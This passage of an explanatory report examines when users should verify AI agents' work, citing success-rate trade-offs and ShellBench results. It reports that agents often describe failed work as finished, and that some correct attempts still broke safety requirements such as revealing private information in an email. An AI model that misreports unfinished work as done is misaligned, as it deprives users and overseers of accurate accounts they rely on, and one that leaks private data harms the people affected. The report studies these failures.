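| 90% | −3.0 minutes | 6.4 minutes |
| 95% | 3.5 minutes | 7.7 minutes |

The better agent gives better results in both columns. But a person who checks the weaker agent gains more than one who doesn't check the stronger agent, so an improvement from 90% to 95% would leave people worse off if they stopped checking because of it. When mistakes are less serious, such as a mediocre restaurant suggestion, it could be sensible not to check.

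An agent's own report does little to help users decide when to check its work, since agents often describe failed work as finished. Some errors are also hard to see because they are omissions. In one ShellBench task, 646 of 846 attempts produced a plan that didn't account for picking a child up from school, though a parent would probably notice that. Among ShellBench attempts that met every correctness requirement, 11.2% still failed a safety requirement, such as not revealing private information in an email. A user who checked only whether the job was done would miss such failures. The model judge may have been too strict, though, since human reviewers upheld only 10 of the 17 safety failures they rechecked.

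Programmers, who make up much of Anthropic's data, can catch an agent's mistakes more easily because they can run the code and see whether it works. A traveller may not discover that an agent booked the wrong date until they reach the hotel.
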